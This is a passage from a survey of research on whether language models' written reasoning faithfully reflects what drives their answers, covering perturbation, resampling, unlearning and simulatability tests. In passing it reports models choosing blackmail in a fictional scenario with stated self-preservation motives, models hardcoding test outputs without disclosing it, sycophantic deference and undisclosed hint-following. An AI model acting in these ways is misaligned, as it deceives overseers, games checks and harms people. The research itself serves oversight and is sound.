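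By contrast, Cheah and colleagues' method rewards the model for disclosing an influence, but it covers only influences that the researchers planted. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a score together with other goals could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. Testing for this requires influences that were not used in training, including ones the model has an incentive to hide.

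## Altering the written reasoning and watching the answer

Hint tests change the question, but evaluators can also keep the question fixed, change the chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes. That way they don't have to guess in advance which hidden influence to add to the question.

### Two routes to an answer

Like a hint, the question can affect the answer directly or through the written reasoning. If the refund agent had decided to approve the refund before writing any reasoning, the question would affect the answer only directly.

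Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by pairing one question with the reasoning for another. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, started from questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and had GPT-4 write variants, in this case replacing Vulcan with Neptune. The reasoning about Vulcan says that the two gods represent different things, and the reasoning about Neptune says that both are gods of the sea. The original answer is no. Two mixed prompts then measure the two effects:

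- Direct effect: ask about Neptune but supply the reasoning about Vulcan. If the answer changes, the question affected it without going through the reasoning.
- Indirect effect: ask about Vulcan but supply the reasoning about Neptune. If the answer changes, the reasoning affected it.

Paul and colleagues measured each effect as a drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
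|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | ChatGPT | 1.0 | 56.3 |
| Grade-school math | GPT-4 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions | ChatGPT | 9.1 | 15.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | 22.2 | 40.0 |

On the math problems, ChatGPT's answers depended almost entirely on the written reasoning, while GPT-4's depended more on the question.

It isn't obvious what a good model should do when the question is about Vulcan and the reasoning is about Neptune. A careful model would notice the mismatch, reject the reasoning and still answer no. This would lower the indirect effect, even though the model had read the reasoning closely. Most of the tests in this section have the same problem.

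### Lanham's four tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four ways of altering the written reasoning and applied them to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Change to the reasoning | Result that counts against it | What that result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer | The answer is already the same | The model didn't need the rest |
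| Add a mistake to one sentence and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model may be ignoring the text |
| Paraphrase it | Accuracy falls | The wording carries information that a reader can't see |
| Replace it with dots | Accuracy rises as much as with real reasoning | Extra computing time helps, not the content |

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to say what share of the whole population owns at least four. It correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, and the model continued from there to a result of 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, so editing the reasoning changed its final answer from a correct one to a wrong one.

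For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues calculated a score that is roughly the average share of answers that changed across all the places where they cut or corrupted the reasoning. A score of zero means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Cutting short | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
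| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. But how much it relied on the reasoning did not predict how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on text completion it made accuracy worse.

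Dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference. So neither extra computing time nor a code hidden in the wording seems to explain why reasoning helped this model.

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model reached its answer before writing the text, and they point out that such reasoning can still be faithful. Suppose a model uses the fact that copper conducts heat to reach the answer that Tom's fingers will feel burnt, and only then writes out these steps. Cutting the text short would not change the answer, yet the text would accurately describe how the model reached it.

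Lanham and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. But a larger model can answer more questions without writing anything down, so the measure may partly reflect ability. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Marasovic, Stringham and Bentham, 2024), a follow-up paper, raises this concern. The addition experiments by Lanham's team are consistent with it, because the model depended less on its reasoning when the sums were easier.

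### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the idea of adding mistakes to agents and described it in the language of structural causal models. Each reasoning step is a variable, and altering step k is an intervention, do(sₖ = sₖ′). The procedure has four steps:

1. An agent built on GPT-4o answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites one step to contradict the original. It can flip the logic, reverse a fact, negate a premise, or swap cause and effect.
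3. The agent continues from the altered step, writing new later steps and a new answer.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates the similarity of the two answers, S, from 0 to 1.

The sensitivity score is 1 − S, so it is high if the answer changed a lot. A case is a violation if the similarity stays above a set threshold even though the alteration was strong enough that the answer should have changed, and the violation rate is the share of such cases. The reported experiment flipped the logic of only the first step.

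| Domain | Average sensitivity | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Math | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the altered first step was a denial that people cause climate change. The agent's final answer was almost identical to its original one, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the agent answers from prior knowledge, and that the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater".

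The size of the experiment is unclear. The set-up describes 500 questions, but the discussion reports 30 audited traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7% (23 of 30). The domain figures can't all come from those 30 traces, because a rounded 96% requires at least 23 traces, 92% at least 12, and 20% at least 5, for a total of at least 40. The percentages are therefore best treated as an illustration of the method.

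A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a violation. Khanzadeh found that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer. The paper calls this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. That seems wrong, because the agent writes every later step anew, so a correction is part of its explanation. If the first step is changed to deny that people cause climate change, and the agent then notes that this conflicts with the evidence on greenhouse gases and concludes as before, a reader can see why the answer didn't change.

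If an agent reasons as though the planted claim were true but still gives its original answer, the answer contradicts the written reasoning. The Ariadne score is the same as when the agent rejects the claim and keeps its answer. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to read the new steps and record whether the agent rejected the claim.

A similar problem arises when an agent has two reasons for a decision. If an evaluator changes "the item is damaged" to "the item is intact" in the refund agent's reasoning, the agent could still approve the refund because the delivery was late and the customer is a member. Ariadne would count this as a violation even if the agent had written down that second reason. These tests alter only what an agent writes, so an evaluator who wants to alter its actions needs replay, which restores the run to an earlier step and lets it continue.

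### How reasoning models recover

Models trained to reason at length usually correct planted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata altered the reasoning chains of nine such models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used 600 competition math problems that all the models could solve, along with science and logic questions. The seven types of alteration included a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain. The model continued each altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

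Almost all of the models recovered from nearly every alteration. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after up to five wrong steps in a row. By Ariadne's standard, this would make them extremely unfaithful.

The written reasoning shows more of what happened than the answer does. In a problem about a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. The model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right," and went back to the equation in the question, so the error affected the reasoning without affecting the answer. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences, which suggests that the model was responding to its own text.

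Expressing doubt also seems to help models recover. When the researchers inserted the opening of an unrelated chain early in the models' reasoning, adding "Wait" after it raised the share of logic questions on which the models recovered by about 20 percentage points.

Paraphrasing the chain did the most damage, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. It removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Afterwards, only 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, and in three models the chains became about 60% shorter. This complicates Lanham's paraphrasing test, because a fall in accuracy may mean that the original wording contained a hidden code, but it may also mean that the paraphrase removed the habit of checking.

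Developers could raise a model's score on planted-error tests by training it not to correct the errors. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, penalized a model during training if its answer stayed the same after an operator in its reasoning changed, such as a minus sign becoming a plus. On grade-school math questions that the model answered correctly, such a change altered the answer 85.1% of the time, up from 22.4% with ordinary training. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

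In Akter and colleagues' example, the altered text contains the false line 20 + 8 = 12. An ordinary model keeps its answer of 12, but the specially trained one changes to 28. They take this as proof that the model depends on its reasoning. It does show that, but the model has also replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The new behaviour is an improvement for someone who wants to predict the answer by reading the reasoning, but it could be dangerous in an agent that may receive false information from a tool.

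### Comparing continuations the model would write itself

Planted text has another drawback, which is that the model might never have written it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model supply the alternatives. To measure how much a sentence matters, they:

1. keep everything before the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times, writing something else in its place or sometimes the same thing again;
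2. discard continuations whose first sentence means much the same as the original;
3. have the model continue 100 times with the original sentence in place;
4. compare the two sets of final answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that Matton and colleagues used for concepts.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. As an invented example, suppose 90% of continuations reach 19 if the model writes "Wait, let me check the first digit," but only 40% do if it writes something else. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

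Bogdan and colleagues tried resampling on 20 chains from one model working on hard math problems, and compared it with cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer. Calculations appeared to matter most when they forced an answer, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered most when they resampled. A likely reason is that once the model has written a plan to convert a number to decimal, it will almost certainly do the calculation, so the plan largely determines the answer. Forcing an answer before the calculation makes the plan look useless because the model hasn't yet carried it out.

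The idea in a removed sentence can also reappear later in the chain, which hides the effect of removing the sentence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples until the idea no longer reappears. It calls the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience, and it measures the sentence's importance using only chains from which the idea is absent.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a fictional scenario in which models often blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The chains contain sentences that appear to state the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Across four models, these sentences disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. They conclude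 that the statements about survival were mostly rationalizations, but the result can't rule out that something like self-preservation influenced the models without appearing in the text.

The same experiments suggest that tests using planted text underestimate the influence of reasoning. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, and sentences copied from other chains, barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

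Resampling also shows where a hidden influence enters the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains in which a model followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the question, gave the model longer and longer openings of each chain, adding one sentence at a time, and had it continue from each opening 100 times. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the openings got longer, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices that each looked reasonable on their own, which adds detail to Zaman and Srivastava's finding that hints act partly through the written reasoning.

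The method takes a lot of compute. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so analysing one explanation of that length, with 100 continuations from each point, would require about 14,400 continuations.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a fact from the text doesn't delete it from the model. If the chain no longer says that copper conducts heat, the model can still recall it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the fact from the model's weights:

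1. Select questions to which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. For each sentence, train a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely.
4. Ask the copy the question again, without letting it write any reasoning.

If the answer changes for at least one sentence, the chain counts as faithful. A second score measures how much the probability of the original answer drops for each sentence. As controls, the researchers check that the copy still answers other questions the same way and retains its general knowledge.

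Unlearning the reasoning changed Llama 3 8B's answers on 39.6% of school science questions, while adding mistakes to the text changed only 16.2%. Sometimes adding mistakes had the larger effect. On yes-or-no questions, it changed 49.7% of Phi-3's answers, compared with 22.2% for unlearning. People's ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with that sentence's effect.

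This test measures whether the text contains knowledge that the model relies on even when it writes nothing. It can't show that the model used its written text, because the copy answers without writing anything. The two kinds of test measure different things, so neither result corrects the other.

Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound. A chain could fail because the unlearning didn't work or because the model had another way to reach the answer, but a pass should mean that the chain is faithful. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) show that a chain can also pass by accident. They repeated the test with Llama 3 8B but made it unlearn either an irrelevant sentence or the original words in scrambled order.

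| What the model unlearned | Chains that passed |
|---|---|
| The actual reasoning step | 36.3% |
| The step's words, shuffled | 24.7% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 22.1% |

In one case, a model answered that eyeglasses are the best example of an object that refracts light. Its answer changed after it unlearned that eyeglasses refract light, but also after it unlearned a sentence about things taking decades to decompose.

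This is probably partly because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. If each sentence has a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a chain of three sentences has a 14% chance of passing and a chain of ten has a 40% chance. Mitsuhashi and colleagues did find that longer chains passed more often, whether their sentences were real or irrelevant.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) proposes scoring a chain by the share of its steps whose unlearning changes the answer. This should stop chance answer changes from adding up in long chains, but a chain with one decisive step out of ten would score only 0.1. Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the control result from the original result, which leaves 14.2 points for irrelevant sentences. They acknowledge that this may not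 isolate the effect exactly, but evaluators still should not report an unlearning score without such a control.

### Used, but not necessarily complete

Even a perfect test of whether the model used its reasoning would leave open whether the reasoning mentions everything that mattered. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* makes this distinction precise. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, it sets three conditions:

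- Sufficiency: C leaves little uncertainty about A. The measure is the entropy H(A | C), calculated with a separate model.
- Completeness: once C is known, P says almost nothing more about A. In symbols, the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

One way to measure the last two is to block the model's attention to either the prompt or the reasoning while it produces the answer. Suppose a prompt hints at option B, and the model chooses B with a probability of 90%. Blocking the prompt lowers that probability to 50%, and blocking the reasoning lowers it to 40%. Counting all the other options as one, the divergence from the normal answers is 0.37 without the prompt and 0.55 without the reasoning. The reasoning is necessary, since removing it makes a large difference, but it is incomplete, because the prompt also affects the answer in a way that the reasoning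 doesn't capture.

Blocking attention ranked two models in the wrong order on necessity, and it measured completeness unreliably when a model was nearly certain of its answer. The paper therefore relies mainly on gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each word would affect the answer. It determined the correct order of the two models by how often each admitted following a hint, 89.4% for one and 54.3% for the other. According to *SIFT* (2026), an audit by human experts could also serve as a benchmark.

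The researchers also used the idea in training. In one task, models could pass the visible tests for a piece of code by hardcoding the expected outputs. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often did this and almost never mentioned it in their reasoning. When the researchers let only the reasoning text contribute directly to the weight updates, the models still cheated, but their reasoning disclosed it much more often.

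*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes dividing the information that predicts a model's response into a part that the meaning of the reasoning supports and a part that comes from elsewhere in the earlier text. The two shares add up to 1, and the paper treats them as the faithful and unfaithful proportions. This split can show that a response depends on both parts, which a yes-or-no verdict would hide.

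If altering the reasoning changes the answer, and chance doesn't explain the change, the model used the text. The text may still be incomplete, as in the 40 chains that carried a professor's influence without mentioning the professor. It may also be wrong, as in the television problem, where the model reached a wrong answer because it relied on the planted 20%.

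## Predicting behaviour from an explanation

An evaluator can test an explanation by checking whether it helps a reader predict what the system will do next. The reader, called a simulator, can be a person or another model. The simulator sees one question, the system's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the system's answers to related questions. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it helps the simulator make these predictions. The same test works for predicting an agent's next action, but most studies use questions with only a few possible answers.

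### Generality and precision

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't. The explanation was plausible but misleading about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

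To score explanations, Chen and colleagues had language models write questions related to each one. Simulators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it didn't. They calculated two scores from the rest:

- Simulation precision = the share of questions on which the system gives the implied answer
- Simulation generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions

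The refund agent's sentence, "I approved because the item was damaged," implies approval for the three other combinations of facts that include damage, but nothing definite about intact items. The agent approves all three of those combinations, so precision is 100%. If we measure similarity by the share of facts that two cases have in common, generality is 0.44. The full refund rule would also have a precision of 100%, but it covers all seven other combinations and has a generality of 0.57. Precision therefore doesn't fall when the agent leaves out a ground for approval.

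On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought did no better overall than post-hoc explanations. Precision can detect bad explanations, since it fell from 83% to 38% when a model had to justify the answer it had rejected. But it had almost no correlation (0.02 or less) with how plausible people found the explanations. Noise in the plausibility ratings can't account for this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38.

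Longer outputs need a different version of the test, because nobody can predict a summary word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the system's output on a new input. Precision was 81% to 89% for GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries but only 51% to 59% for its medical suggestions. They suggest that the test is better suited to tasks that depend on a general skill than to those that depend on particular facts.

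### Normalized Simulatability Gain

A precision of 80% may owe little to the explanation, because a simulator that saw only the original answer might do just as well. Mayne and colleagues therefore have each simulator predict once without the explanation and once with it:

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative score means that it made the predictions worse.

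Suppose a simulator is told only that the refund agent approved one request, and predicts approval every time. It is right for 5 of the 8 combinations of facts. A simulator whose predictions are based on the agent's sentence, interpreted as "approve only if damaged", is right for 7 of the 8, missing only the intact item that arrives late for a member. The NSG is (7/8 − 5/8) / (1 − 5/8), or two thirds.

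Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets. Most inputs were short profiles, such as a patient's age, chest pain and blood pressure, from which the model made a yes-or-no prediction. The second input in each pair was usually another real record that differed in at most two features. Because the changed features are relevant to the prediction, this design avoids the vanishing signal of hint tests. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as simulators.

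Explanations improved predictions of behaviour for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones. NSG varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

Some of the shortfall is due to chance, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models scored 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of their estimated maximums.

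An explanation counted as highly misleading if all five simulators were wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some simulators may have been wrong without the explanation too, so these figures could overstate how often explanations mislead.

In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, giving the principle that it should not take active measures when the number of deaths is equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again. But most misleading explanations did not follow this pattern. For example, when models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading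 if education or occupation changed, but not if sex, race or age did.

### Explanations written by other models

An explanation might help a simulator simply because it contains useful information about the task. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Explained models | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
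|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't. In a summary of the paper, they add that this doesn't necessarily mean models observe their own reasoning, since training may have taught them facts about themselves. The table also shows that another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of an NSG score doesn't depend on the system reporting anything about itself.

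Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar result in reading comprehension. They had GPT-5 mini predict a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Giving it the model's own chain of thought raised the share of exact matches by 18.4 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 22.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an average of 20.3. Giving it Llama 3 8B's chain of thought instead raised the share by an average of 18.2 points, again about nine tenths as much. Hong and Roth compare the 18.2 points with the 24.0 that Llama's chain of thought added when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama itself. Their comparison makes the model-specific part of the gain look larger, but it also changes which model is being predicted.

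The form of the explanation also mattered. Quoting the sentence that an importance-score method ranked as most influential on the answer added 10 to 17 points. Naming the most influential word added almost nothing, and the models' post-hoc explanations added only 3 to 4 points.

### People as simulators

An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026), tested people as well as models. It used 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven follow-ups. For example, if the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, a follow-up might be about a sports car. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then predicted it again after reading the explanation.

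Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from thinking about the question twice, but the result is still worrying because people became much more confident while hardly improving. One participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

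Model simulators seemed to benefit far more. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. But on one set of follow-ups, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing yes or no at random. This is probably because the models could decline to answer. If so, part of their gain came from guessing more often.

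The model simulators matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they had asked only what an explanation implies. A high score with model simulators is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help people.

### CHIVE

These studies choose the questions in advance, so they may miss the behaviour that most needs explaining. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduced CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which looks for surprising behaviour and then runs experiments to explain it. It has four steps:

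1. Sample: run the explained model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen: have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses.
3. Investigate: have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
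4. Verify: have a judge model rate how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

One investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The investigator tried several edits:

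| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what they do | 73% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |

The names evidently misled Gemma, and mostly in combination. The experiments also ruled out the rest of the script as the cause.

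CHIVE can find unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 shows and asked it to pick two for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought included the claim that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues use only CHIVE's measured results as correct answers, because many of its written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation, they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out anything in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator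 had thought them worth testing.

They then keep only claims with a concrete cause and an edit that changes one thing and gives the same result when repeated. This filtering and the balancing of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294. The selection favours behaviour with a simple explanation, but the main findings also held for the full set.

### Tools that read activations

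Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels. The simulator read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, calling one of the tools up to five times.

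The score is the chance that the simulator gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for Gemma:

| Simulator | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
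| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any simulator, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies, but there researchers had trained an unusual behaviour into the model, which often left concepts in its activations that weren't in the prompt.

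The tools sometimes provided useful information but rarely identified causes. Their output usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour, both of which the simulator could already see in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 3 of 479 true claims.

Some descriptions were misleading. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the simulator wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

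The test excluded methods that alter activations, because they come close to running the experiment whose result the simulator is supposed to predict. In a blog post about the study, the researchers add that Anthropic often uses the tested tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, and often to find out what a model believed. The tools may work better there, but until someone shows that they do, the researchers advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. That advice is reasonable, since the tools failed on simpler cases in which experiments could check them.

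### Training models to predict and explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, each on CHIVE's claims about its own behaviour. The models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would have changed what they did. Both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 on new claims. Both also became better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints.

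This probably isn't introspection. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Mayne and colleagues infer self-knowledge from the small advantage they found. This result doesn't support that inference, though the two tasks are different.

A yes-or-no prediction is useful only to someone who already suspects the cause. The researchers therefore also trained the models to write open-ended explanations. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had affected its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model learned to cite the hint as a cause almost regardless of whether it had any effect. When the hint was the user's opinion, the smaller model cited it in 84% of the cases where it had affected the answer and 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

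On new CHIVE investigations, the untrained models' explanations didn't help simulators. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific edits that often would not have worked. So an NSG of about a third on short profiles is a poor guide to how well models explain strange mistakes in ordinary conversations.

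Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made simulation itself the training signal. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Pair each question with a counterfactual, which is either the same question without a planted cue or a related question written by a model.
2. Have the model being trained answer both questions.
3. Have a simulator read the chain of thought for the first question and predict the answer to the second. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
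4. Have the model rewrite chains that fail, for up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model to make successful chains more likely and failed ones less likely.

The method worked well for planted cues. On one dataset, the simulator detected 87% of the cues that had changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a woman has eaten her husband's donut, and the user thinks this is no big deal. The trained model still defers to the user, but readers can now see this because it reasons that eating the donut was inconsiderate and then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

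The method taught models to report a particular kind of influence, but not to explain themselves in general. With related questions instead of cues, accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from changes in the model's answers, since a simulator that never saw the reasoning improved too. Training on one kind of counterfactual didn't help with the other. The method also did little for cues that argue against an option. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score for detecting real influences and avoiding false alarms rose from 53% to 57% with these cues, and from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an option.

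### Is predictive value the same as faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues base NSG on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, from causal faithfulness, which is whether the written text helped produce the answer. Reasoning that a model writes after settling on its answer, as in the copper example, can accurately describe how the model reached that answer without having helped produce it.

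Mayne and colleagues expect this to become more common as models do more of their reasoning before they write anything. Tests that alter the written reasoning would then fail a growing number of accurate explanations, while NSG could still score them. The argument is sound, but if the answer doesn't depend on the text, nothing in the process forces the text to match the reasoning, so an evaluator has to rely on the predictions.

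A low NSG doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. A supervisor who knows the refund rule can already predict every decision, so even a perfect explanation can't improve the predictions. This is probably why the stronger simulator in the January study gained only half as much as the weaker one. A faithful explanation may also be too complex to use. Chen and colleagues give a model's weights as an example.

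The score also depends on which related inputs the evaluator chooses. For the refund case in which all three facts hold, "approve only if damaged" can look harmful or helpful:

| Other cases tested | Right if the simulator always predicts approval | Right with the explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact changed | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Undefined, but accuracy falls |
| One or two facts changed | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1/2 |
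| Any number of facts changed | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2/3 |

For inputs less similar to the original, an explanation may leave out information needed to predict the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model explaining that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a simulator needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give.

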